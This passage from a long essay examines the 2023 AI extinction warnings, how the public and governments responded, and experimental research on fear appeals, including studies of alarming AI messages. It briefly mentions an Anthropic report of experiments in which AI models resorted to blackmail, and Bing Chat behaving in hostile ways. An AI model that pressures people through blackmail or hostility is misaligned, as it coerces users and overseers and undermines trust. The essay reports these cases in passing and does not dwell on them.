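Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, the day the letter became public, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Elon Musk, the heads of the smaller AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, and two of the field's best-known researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Three research scientists at DeepMind signed, but the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes no leaders of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that some early names were false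 because the letter leaked before its release and pranksters added people who had never agreed to sign.

Yudkowsky (2023) refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little, though he allowed that six months would be better than nothing. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for Time magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He believed that otherwise everyone would die, including children, and that politicians would act only once they understood that their own children would die too. The article is a real example of the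 frightening version of a warning, but Yudkowsky was not exaggerating, since he believed every word.

The third warning came on 30 May and was one sentence long. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), it said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. A short preamble, which AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* reproduces, explained that experts found it hard to voice such concerns and that the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of how many shared them. This was close to an attempt to create the fire alarm that Yudkowsky had said would never come.

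| Warning | What it asked for | Who backed it | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 29 March | A six-month halt to training above GPT-4 | Prominent researchers, Musk, heads of smaller AI companies | Urgent, with a hopeful ending |
| Time article, 29 March | An indefinite worldwide shutdown, enforced by airstrikes if necessary | Yudkowsky alone | Grief and dread |
| Extinction statement, 30 May | Nothing specific | Prominent researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Flat |

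The heads of the leading companies signed only the extinction statement, which they could sign without agreeing to do anything. Their signatures still mattered because they showed each chief executive that his rivals admitted to the same fear. But in the two-developer game described earlier, a developer also needs some confidence that its rival will stop, and the statement did not provide that because it was only about priorities.

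### Nobody paused

No leading developer announced a pause in response to any of the three. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter in March, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Altman told an audience in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the company's own plan and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. The companies kept working on their next models during the six months, but nobody released one clearly better than GPT-4, so the products alone could give the impression of a pause.

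The Future of Life Institute thought a pause could work because it believed that the companies would like to stop but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. That describes an assurance game fairly well. The letter did little to solve it, though, because no company could promise on behalf of the others and nobody had inspectors ready to check compliance. The institute conceded that the coordination it wanted would take longer than six months. It hoped, more modestly, that the call for a pause would build political will.

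### What the public thought

On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 41% strongly supported it, 28% somewhat supported it, 13% were opposed and the rest were unsure. But YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for the pause, and mentioned no critics. When it asked a separate group without any preamble, support was 58%. Mentioning the letter therefore seems to have raised support by about ten points, and most people would have backed a pause without it.

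Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, put the same question to 1,099 Americans between May and July 2023 and also found 69% support. With wording that reflected the critics' view, support was 66%. They also found that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI down, and about as many supported public campaigns to slow it.

These large majorities probably overstate how much people wanted a slowdown. Only 49% of the same respondents said AI was developing too fast, while 30% thought the pace was fine. Some of the 71% were presumably agreeing with whatever the survey proposed. Support also looks weaker when a question mentions legal enforcement. In one poll from the research group AI Impacts' roundup for 2023, 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it, although the organization behind that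 poll campaigns for caution. None of these questions measured how much the issue mattered to respondents.

Most of the worry also predates the warnings. In an earlier survey that Anthis and colleagues ran at the end of 2021, a year before ChatGPT, 69% of respondents agreed that AI might harm future generations, and 51% that it might harm them personally. By April and May 2023 the figures were 75% and 59%. The letter and the Time article had appeared by then, but so had ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

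Concern about extinction shows a similar pattern. *New survey* describes two YouGov polls from April 2023, each of which found about 46% of Americans at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. Anthis and colleagues asked the same question between May and July, when the extinction statement was in the news, and got 51.5%. They could not test whether the difference was more than chance.

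The behavior of AI systems may have frightened people more than any letter did. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a LessWrong post, points to the uproar over Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that behaved in hostile ways soon after its release in early 2023. Gary Marcus, long skeptical of the abilities of language models, said he had grown more worried about the dangers, partly because OpenAI and Microsoft had deployed their systems so fast. The post's writer welcomed such scares as chances to persuade people, but feared that clumsy advocates would polarize the subject, as had happened with climate change in the United States. The writer worried most about overconfidence, because a listener who hears that doom is 99% certain will decide that the speaker is crazy before hearing the assumptions behind the number.

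That fear mostly concerned people like Yudkowsky, and the Time article was the most likely of the three warnings to repel its readers. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that took its title from the article and quoted it at length, reported sending the article to four friends who did not work on AI. The first friend could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and favored a drastic slowdown. The second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought and thought its argument skipped steps. Another commenter expected the article to alienate people who would otherwise have helped, while a third thought extreme demands tend to increase support for moderate groups.

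The commenters disagreed most sharply about the airstrikes, and their disagreement depended on the probability of doom. One called the plan worth considering if doom is 99% certain but "absolutely insane" if the chance is below 20%, since bombing Chinese data centers could start a nuclear war. Others replied that Yudkowsky was only being frank about what treating AI like nuclear weapons would mean, and that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions first. A demand as large as his persuades only people who already accept roughly his estimate of the risk.

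Any backlash the article provoked did not show up as a partisan split that year. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reports an August 2023 poll in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

### How much governments owed to the warnings

On 29 March, the day the pause letter became public, the British government published a plan for light regulation of AI. On 7 June it announced an international summit on AI safety. *Big bang, low bar* notes that officials were discussing extinction in the White House and 10 Downing Street before the summit met at Bletchley Park in November. Governments signed a declaration there acknowledging that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that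 test advanced models.

The extinction statement has the best claim to some of the credit. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it word for word in a speech to the European Parliament, which is unusually direct evidence that the warning reached her. The statement also probably made it easier for a government to hold a summit about catastrophe without looking foolish.

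But the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement, and his office reported that they had discussed existential threats. He would probably have heard the same message without a public campaign. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made some government response likely, and the European Union had proposed its AI Act in 2021. The warnings seem to deserve some credit for the summit's focus on extreme risks, but less for the decision to act on AI at all.

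The results also fell well short of what the letter requested. The declaration did not commit anyone to stop training AI models, and the institutes could test models but could not block their release. Britain and the United States dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, when the institutes became the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Was it advertising?

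Many critics distrusted the motives behind the warnings. In the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), the Los Angeles Times also asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. A product that might end humanity sounds powerful, which appeals to investors. Companies that ask for regulation may also hope for rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

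This suspicion applies differently to the two petitions. A pause on training above GPT-4 would have delayed OpenAI while others caught up, so the letter stood to benefit OpenAI's rivals, such as Musk. The incumbents supported the extinction statement, but it asked for no rules they could profit from. When asked whether its letter fueled hype, the Future of Life Institute replied that very capable AI might really be close, and that the implications would be profound if so. That answers the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't show that the effect on investors was harmless, because a sincere warning can promote a product as effectively as a cynical one.

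Companies' later conduct is better evidence of their motives than their signatures are. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the largest developers. A company had some reason to support such a law whether it wanted to keep out rivals or was frightened of AI. The simplest reading is that OpenAI's leaders could worry about extinction and still resist rules that would burden the company.

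### Did it crowd out present harms?

Critics also complained that talk of extinction distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of the journal Nature, who wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in content but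 not in writing quality. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. The second and third experiments also asked how likely the harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, ratings for immediate harms should have fallen.

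| Rating of immediate harms | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment (1–5) | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, third experiment (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Impact, second experiment (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, third experiment (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, second experiment (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

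A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they were testing many hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by chance. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment gives the critics some support, but its p-value is just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, and most of the other changes were in the opposite direction. Reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or jobs.

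The experiments answer only part of the complaint. People can rate one danger highly without rating another lower, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited space on the front page. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines just after people had read them, so they can't show what months of such coverage would do.

Participants thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones but rated the impact of the two as about equal. The equal impact ratings are worse news for people who want to raise the alarm. Perhaps the scale was too short to show a difference. Or perhaps many people do not take in what extinction would mean even when asked to suppose that it happens. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that reasons like these explain why warnings centered on extinction have not produced sustained mobilization.

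### Did earlier warnings attract the builders?

The most damaging charge is that alarm about AI helped create the companies it is now directed at. The evidence for this is good in OpenAI's case. Altman's remark about the greatest threat to humanity, which Senator Blumenthal later quoted to him, dates from early 2015. In May that year he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI in December. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a critic, but his 2015 email shows the same reasoning.

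Anthropic fits the same pattern. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 because they wanted a company more focused on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, led its first funding round of $124 million and signed the pause letter two years later.

Alarm most clearly changed who built large models. Its effect on the pace of AI is harder to judge. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Someone would very likely have built large models anyway, though perhaps later and with fewer competitors.

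The early warnings would also have appealed to builders. Their message to ambitious people was that superintelligence was possible, that it would be immensely powerful, and that the outcome depended on whether its makers were careful. As the game between two developers showed, such a message can raise the value of winning more than it raises the fear of catastrophe. The warnings of 2023 were calls to stop, which are less inviting, and by then ChatGPT had already shown investors that AI was worth their money. Musk is the obvious exception, since he signed a call for a pause and then presented xAI as a safer alternative to its rivals.

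### Two predictions of failure

In 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. He thought dangerous AI was probably more than ten years away, but press coverage made it sound imminent. By 2028, he suggested, AI might have been useful for years without causing a catastrophe, and the "2023 furore" would look silly. Politicians who had staked their reputations on it would be reluctant to listen again, just as the real danger arrived. He advised campaigners to say plainly that nobody knew the timing, and to stay on good terms with critics who focused on present harms, because those critics might look right in five years. A reader replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would think the early warnings foolish. The writer called this a strong counterargument.

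So far the reply has held up better than the prediction. AI has improved quickly since 2023, and most Americans now think it is moving too fast. But many governments have become less interested in the subject. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. A new American administration and rivalry with China explain this better than failed predictions do.

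In a 2025 essay, a critic of AI "doomers" called their political strategy hopelessly confused. He thought they had inspired OpenAI by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful, and were now repeating the mistake with governments. He argued that a state that came to believe this would develop AI for its military, as the United States had done with other powerful inventions, rather than regulate it to a halt. He also saw no reason why going slower would lead to more careful decisions. Some readers answered that the point of a delay was technical research, which accumulates whether or not institutions improve, but one of them gave himself only about a 25% chance of solving the problem in a hundred years.

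The essay's first prediction looks right, since no government has stopped AI development. The second has some support. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But armed forces wanted AI because it was useful and because China was developing it too, and they would have known both without warnings about extinction.

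The Future of Life Institute published another open letter in October 2025 with a larger demand, the ban on superintelligence mentioned earlier. The statement made scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in" conditions for lifting the ban. Hinton, Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed again, alongside people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. Employees of AI companies issued their own letter in July 2026.

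## Experiments on frightening messages

Polls could not separate the effect of the 2023 warnings from that of ChatGPT. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who reads a warning and who reads something else. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s, mostly on messages about health and safety. They call a message a fear appeal if it describes the harm that awaits people who ignore its advice. A call to pause AI is an unusual fear appeal because most people who hear it cannot pause AI themselves.

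### Threat first, then efficacy

The most widely used theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. Earlier work had suggested that frightened people can respond in two ways: they can try to control the danger, or they can try to control their fear. Witte's model explains how they come to do one or the other:

1. The listener judges the threat. This has two parts, severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to the listener). If the threat seems small, the listener ignores the message and the process stops.
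2. If the threat seems serious, the listener becomes afraid and judges efficacy, which also has two parts. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out.
3. If efficacy seems high, the listener acts to reduce the danger. If it seems low, the listener acts to reduce the fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or turning against the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages against heavy drinking, calls this last reaction reactance.

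Suppose a woman reads in a newspaper that AI may kill everyone within ten years, and she accepts that this would include her. But the article doesn't suggest anything she could do, and she can't think of anything that would make a difference. She might turn the page, decide that the experts are cranks, or conclude that nobody can stop technology anyway. Any of these reactions would make her feel better without making a pause more likely.

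Now suppose the article adds that her senator will vote next month on a bill to cap the largest training runs, and prints the office's phone number. She can make the call, but she will think it worthwhile only if she believes that it might sway the senator, that the bill might pass, and that a cap in one country would help even if others carried on. A smoker deciding whether to quit has a much easier judgment to make, because quitting protects his own lungs whatever other smokers do.

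Campaigners can therefore easily supply self-efficacy, with a phone number or a draft letter, but response efficacy is much harder to supply. They would need to show that public pressure has stopped a technology before, or that rival countries are willing to negotiate. A more frightening description of the danger would not show either. In Witte's account it could even hurt, because people turn to controlling their fear rather than the danger when the threat outweighs their sense of efficacy.

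Frightened people may also respond in a way the speaker did not recommend. Someone who founds an AI company out of fear, as Sam Altman seems partly to have done, is trying to control the danger as he sees it.

### What health researchers found

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants, in *Appealing to Fear*, the largest analysis of fear appeals up to that time. People who received a fear appeal scored 0.29 standard deviations higher (d = 0.29) than comparison groups on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behavior. This means the average person who received a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

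Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages worked better if they included a statement about efficacy, but found no evidence that messages without one backfired. They also found no support for the old theory that very frightening messages do worse than moderately frightening ones because people shut them out. They conclude that fear appeals nearly always help and that researchers have identified no conditions in which they do harm. This is the most encouraging result in the literature for people who want to raise the alarm about AI.

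A stricter 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok is much less encouraging. They reasoned that a test of Witte's theory has to vary threat and efficacy separately, so that frightening and mild messages are each tested with and without an effective remedy. They also required studies to measure behavior, rather than thoughts or intentions. Only six studies qualified. In these, a more threatening message changed behavior only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and raising efficacy changed behavior only when the threat was high (d = 0.71).

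These two figures also suggest what a frightening message does when it offers no remedy. Call the effect of adding a remedy to a mild message e, and measure everything from a mild message without a remedy:

mild message with remedy = e

frightening message with remedy = e + 0.31

frightening message without remedy = e + 0.31 − 0.71 = e − 0.40

Peters, Ruiter and Kok could not distinguish e from zero. If e is zero, a frightening message without a remedy leaves people 0.40 standard deviations worse off than a mild one. If e is 0.40, the frightening message makes no difference. The true effect could differ from both, because estimates from six studies are imprecise and need not add up exactly. The review therefore gives some reason to fear that frightening messages without a remedy backfire, but it doesn't establish that they do.

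Both reviews found that efficacy makes fear appeals more effective. They differ on what happens without it, largely because they measured different outcomes and included different kinds of studies. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined attitudes and intentions with behavior, and attitudes are easier to change. They also accepted many study designs that Peters, Ruiter and Kok excluded, which gave them far more data, but fewer of their studies separated the effect of threat from that of efficacy. Organizations disagree too. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favors fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, which works to prevent drug abuse, considers them ineffective.

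For AI, the stricter review is probably the better guide. A leaflet about lung cancer may contain no efficacy statement, but smokers already know that quitting would help. People reading about AI and extinction have no such background knowledge. When a health message works without an efficacy statement, it may be because readers already knew what to do, so its success is weak evidence that a warning will work on readers who don't.

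Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages that stressed susceptibility but not severity improved intentions and behavior, whereas the evidence for messages that stressed only severity was mixed. Warnings about extinction usually stress only severity. The reader may not feel that the harm will happen to her, or soon. The frightening version of the warning described earlier asks her to think of her daughter, which stresses susceptibility without changing the forecast.

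Fear appeals also worked better for actions people take once, such as getting vaccinated, than for actions they must repeat, such as exercising. This suggests that alarm is better suited to getting signatures on a petition than to keeping volunteers at work for the years a treaty might take. A campaign could partly get around this by asking many people for one small act each.

It remains unclear whether fear itself persuades people. Only 71 of the 248 studies in the analysis measured how afraid people were. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled experiments on road-safety messages and found a strong correlation of 0.64, among 619 people, between receiving a frightening message and reporting fear. But these messages usually inform people too, and the information may be what changes their minds.

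### Sharing and effort in the climate study

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking, because no individual can do much about it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging people to act on climate change. A total of 258 researchers collected data in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports 59,508 eligible participants.

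One of the eleven was a text about the effects of climate change, written in the style critics call "doom and gloom". A control group read an unrelated passage of fiction. The researchers then measured participants' belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share climate information on social media. They also measured effort by letting participants work through pages of a tedious number-checking task, with each completed page funding the planting of a real tree.

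The gloomy text raised willingness to share by about 12%, more than any other approach. But none of the eleven approaches led people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer. Support for policies rose most, by 2.6%, among people who wrote a letter to a member of a future generation. The effects were mostly small and largely limited to people who were not climate skeptics.

These results fit Witte's model only loosely. Participants could easily do the tree task and knew that it produced a tree, so under the model one might expect frightened people to work harder at it. Perhaps they thought that one tree made no difference to the climate, or they may just have been tired of the study by then. In either case, their willingness to share was a poor predictor of how much they would work on the task.

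Sharing a frightening text still has some value for people who want to stop AI, because it could help start a preference cascade. But it could also make fear more visible than calm, a distortion Kaj Sotala saw on LessWrong. And even if a movement's message spreads widely, few of its new supporters may be willing to give up an evening for it.

The policy result is more relevant here because a pause is a policy. The letter encouraged people to think about somebody who would live with the consequences, which was emotional but did not have to be frightening. Campaigners who assume they must either frighten people or bore them may be overlooking this kind of message.

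### Which AI dangers people say would move them

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 people in the United States to test 18 messages they had written about AI. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages, and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent therefore saw each message about three times, alongside different alternatives.

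Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, and those about existential risk came last. The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages, so it shows that people preferred the ones about jobs, but not how many people would sign anything after reading one. The ranking would be the same if the top message persuaded 2% of people and the bottom one 1%, or if they persuaded 40% and 5%. People can also choose a message because the topic seems important or acceptable, without being any more likely to act on it. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely thought of political action, and many saw retraining as their own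 responsibility.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. The low average for mental health was mostly due to one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, because people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Since one message can change a theme's average that much, different messages about extinction might have scored better.

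Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several explanations for the result, including that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. The researchers acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI, and their results count somewhat against it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but they did better than messages about existential risk. In the health studies, 89 of the 248 messages mentioned death, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found none of the differences that the theory behind this explanation predicts. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people engage with dangers they can connect to their own lives. This seems more plausible, and is close to the idea of susceptibility in Witte's model.

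Data on internet searches are consistent with that. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the extinction statement appeared in May 2023, but from a very low base, and the summit at Bletchley Park hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose during news coverage of a California teenager who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The search figures are relative and sensitive to the news, so they can't show that many people wanted new laws. But one death that readers could picture seems to have interested more of them in regulation than the prospect of everyone dying did.

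Trippenbach and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to begin with jobs and children. They hope the resulting laws would also reduce catastrophic risks. The measures they list are safety testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers, none of which is a pause. They also concede that such a campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots. Those limits may be enough to satisfy worried parents, so the campaign could raise the salience of AI, which is the second step toward a pause, and still lead politicians toward a different policy.

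Someone who fears extinction can honestly campaign about jobs if she is also worried about jobs. But if she hides the fear that motivates her, she is doing what Connor Leahy and Gabe object to.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested whether an argument about extinction changes minds by surveying an audience at Harvard University before and after an event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys.

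The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The median can exaggerate a change because it can only move a whole range at a time. If each answer is replaced by the midpoint of its range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

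The changes depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining person had heard nothing about the topic. The groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with better-informed people. The fall among the experts came from two people and could easily be due to chance.

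The Harvard audience also rated the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the event, 93% agreed with it, so the event could hardly convince more of them, and afterward 96% agreed. In a national poll in July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. The share of the audience who strongly agreed rose more, from 73% to 85%, or by about eleven people.

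This study is weak evidence about the effect of alarm. The audience chose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed after an hour on another subject. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. People who have just heard a speaker argue for something may also feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study, although they acknowledge most of these problems.

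The event was mostly a discussion, with objections and answers, and Kestin and Soares did not measure how frightened anyone felt, so even at face value the results do not isolate the effect of fear. The newcomers may have changed their minds because the arguments were new to them. If so, warnings are best used to inform people who have never thought about the subject, and repeating them to an audience that already knows them will achieve little. The survey also did not ask whether people supported a pause or thought one was possible. Someone could have raised their estimate of the danger without becoming more hopeful about preventing it.

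### Readers of the "Doomsday" articles

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about frightening texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, although they were mainly studying whether people think differently about AI when writers describe it in human terms, such as "thinking" or "deciding". They added a condition they called "Doomsday" to check that reading a text could change people's views at all within one session.

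The Doomsday readers were 97 American adults with no background in computer science. They read excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks from AI, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by Anthropic on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues gave the other 718 participants neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. The researchers assigned the articles at random and surveyed everyone before and after they read them.

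| Measure (average score) | Doomsday, before | Doomsday, after | Doomsday change | Changes in the four neutral groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (higher is more positive) | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Ability of testing to make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Fear that humans will lose control | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29* |

*One neutral group fell by 0.41 and another by 0.69.

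The first two changes were very unlikely to be due to chance. Hou and colleagues calculated them by comparing the Doomsday readers' later answers with their earlier ones. The neutral groups' scores moved slightly in the opposite direction, which strengthens the result. Compared with those groups, the Doomsday readers ended up about half a point more pessimistic on both measures.

The last row compares answers to different statements about losing control of AI, and the later statements were more extreme. One was that humans might be unable to turn off advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers, so the frightening articles may have increased this fear too. Hou and colleagues did not test that comparison and consider the result inconclusive.

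The fall in confidence in testing matters most for a pause. In Witte's terms, the readers lost some response efficacy, meaning they became less sure that a particular remedy works. An advocate of a pause might welcome this, because a pause looks more reasonable to people who no longer believe that companies can make AI safe by testing it. But a reader who loses faith in testing may also lose faith in every other remedy, including a pause, which depends on inspections and technical limits. The survey had no questions about other remedies, so its results can't distinguish skepticism about testing from general hopelessness.

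The articles also did not change whom people held responsible when AI caused harm. The survey described cases such as a restaurant's chatbot giving out the wrong opening hours, and people ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility. The Doomsday readers placed about as much responsibility on developers afterward as before. These cases had little to do with extinction, so the result may not apply to larger dangers. Still, a campaign can't assume that fear of AI alone will turn voters against AI companies.

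### Frightening words and frightening facts

Most of these studies do not test whether stating a danger in a frightening way works better than stating the same danger calmly, which is what people who defend alarmist framing claim.

| Study | What it compared | Did it test frightening wording? |
|---|---|---|
| Health experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues | Fear appeals and various comparison messages | In some cases, but others also changed the facts |
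| The six studies in Peters, Ruiter and Kok | More and less threatening messages, with high or low efficacy | Closest, though a greater threat can mean different facts |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | A gloomy climate text and an unrelated text | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages on six AI topics | No, mainly topics |
| Kestin and Soares | The same audience before and after an event | No |
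| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday | Articles on AI dangers and neutral articles on AI | No, the facts differed too |
| Hou and colleagues, main experiment | The same facts in human-like and technical language | It tested wording, but not fear |

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, described in the last section, also compared topics.

An old breast cancer study that Tannenbaum and colleagues use as an example shows how easily tone and content get mixed. Both messages in one pair said that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease, but one added "You also run that risk!", which makes the pair a fair test of wording. In another pair, one message stressed that many women die of breast cancer, and the other that doctors can often cure it if they find it early. These messages differ in the information they give as well as in how frightening they are, so if the first works better,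 the result doesn't show whether the fear or the information was the reason.

The main experiment by Hou and colleagues is the only AI study in the table that held the facts constant and changed the wording throughout. Human-like language made almost no difference, whether the articles described language models or recommendation systems, while the Doomsday articles changed people's views in a single sitting. Hou and colleagues infer that substance may matter more than style. This is a reason to doubt that better phrasing will make people heed a warning they have ignored. But calling a program "smart" is much milder than asking a parent to imagine a child's death, so the result does not settle how much fear can change people's views.

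One result in the message test weakly supports alarmist framing. Among messages about jobs and those about children, the ones that stressed the risk did better than the ones that appealed to consensus or told a story. But each theme had only three messages, so the comparison depends on a few sentences.

A better experiment would not be difficult to design. Researchers could write one article about the danger from advanced AI, with the same probability, date and sources in every copy. Half the copies would be calm and half frightening, and half of each kind would end with a specific action and evidence that it could work. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* used this design. It randomly assigned women to read articles that varied in threat and efficacy, then measured their intentions to follow precautions.

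To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between a calm and a frightening article, researchers would need about 390 readers of each. To detect that adding an action changes the effect of fear by the same amount, they would need about 780 readers for each of the four versions, or about 3,100 in all. Only 97 people read the Doomsday articles, but Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than three times the 3,100 needed.

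The researchers would also have to ask about a coordinated pause, which the three AI studies above did not do. YouGov's April 2023 poll asked about a pause in two wordings, but these differed in whether they mentioned an endorsement, not in how frightening they were. Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen reported in 2025 that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI. Support for development is closer to the question, but a person can want AI to develop more slowly and still oppose a halt.

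### Attitudes after reading and actions later

In all three AI studies, people answered questions during a survey or soon after hearing or reading something. The researchers did not question them again a month later to see whether their views had lasted. They also did not record whether anyone voted differently, gave money or wrote to a politician.

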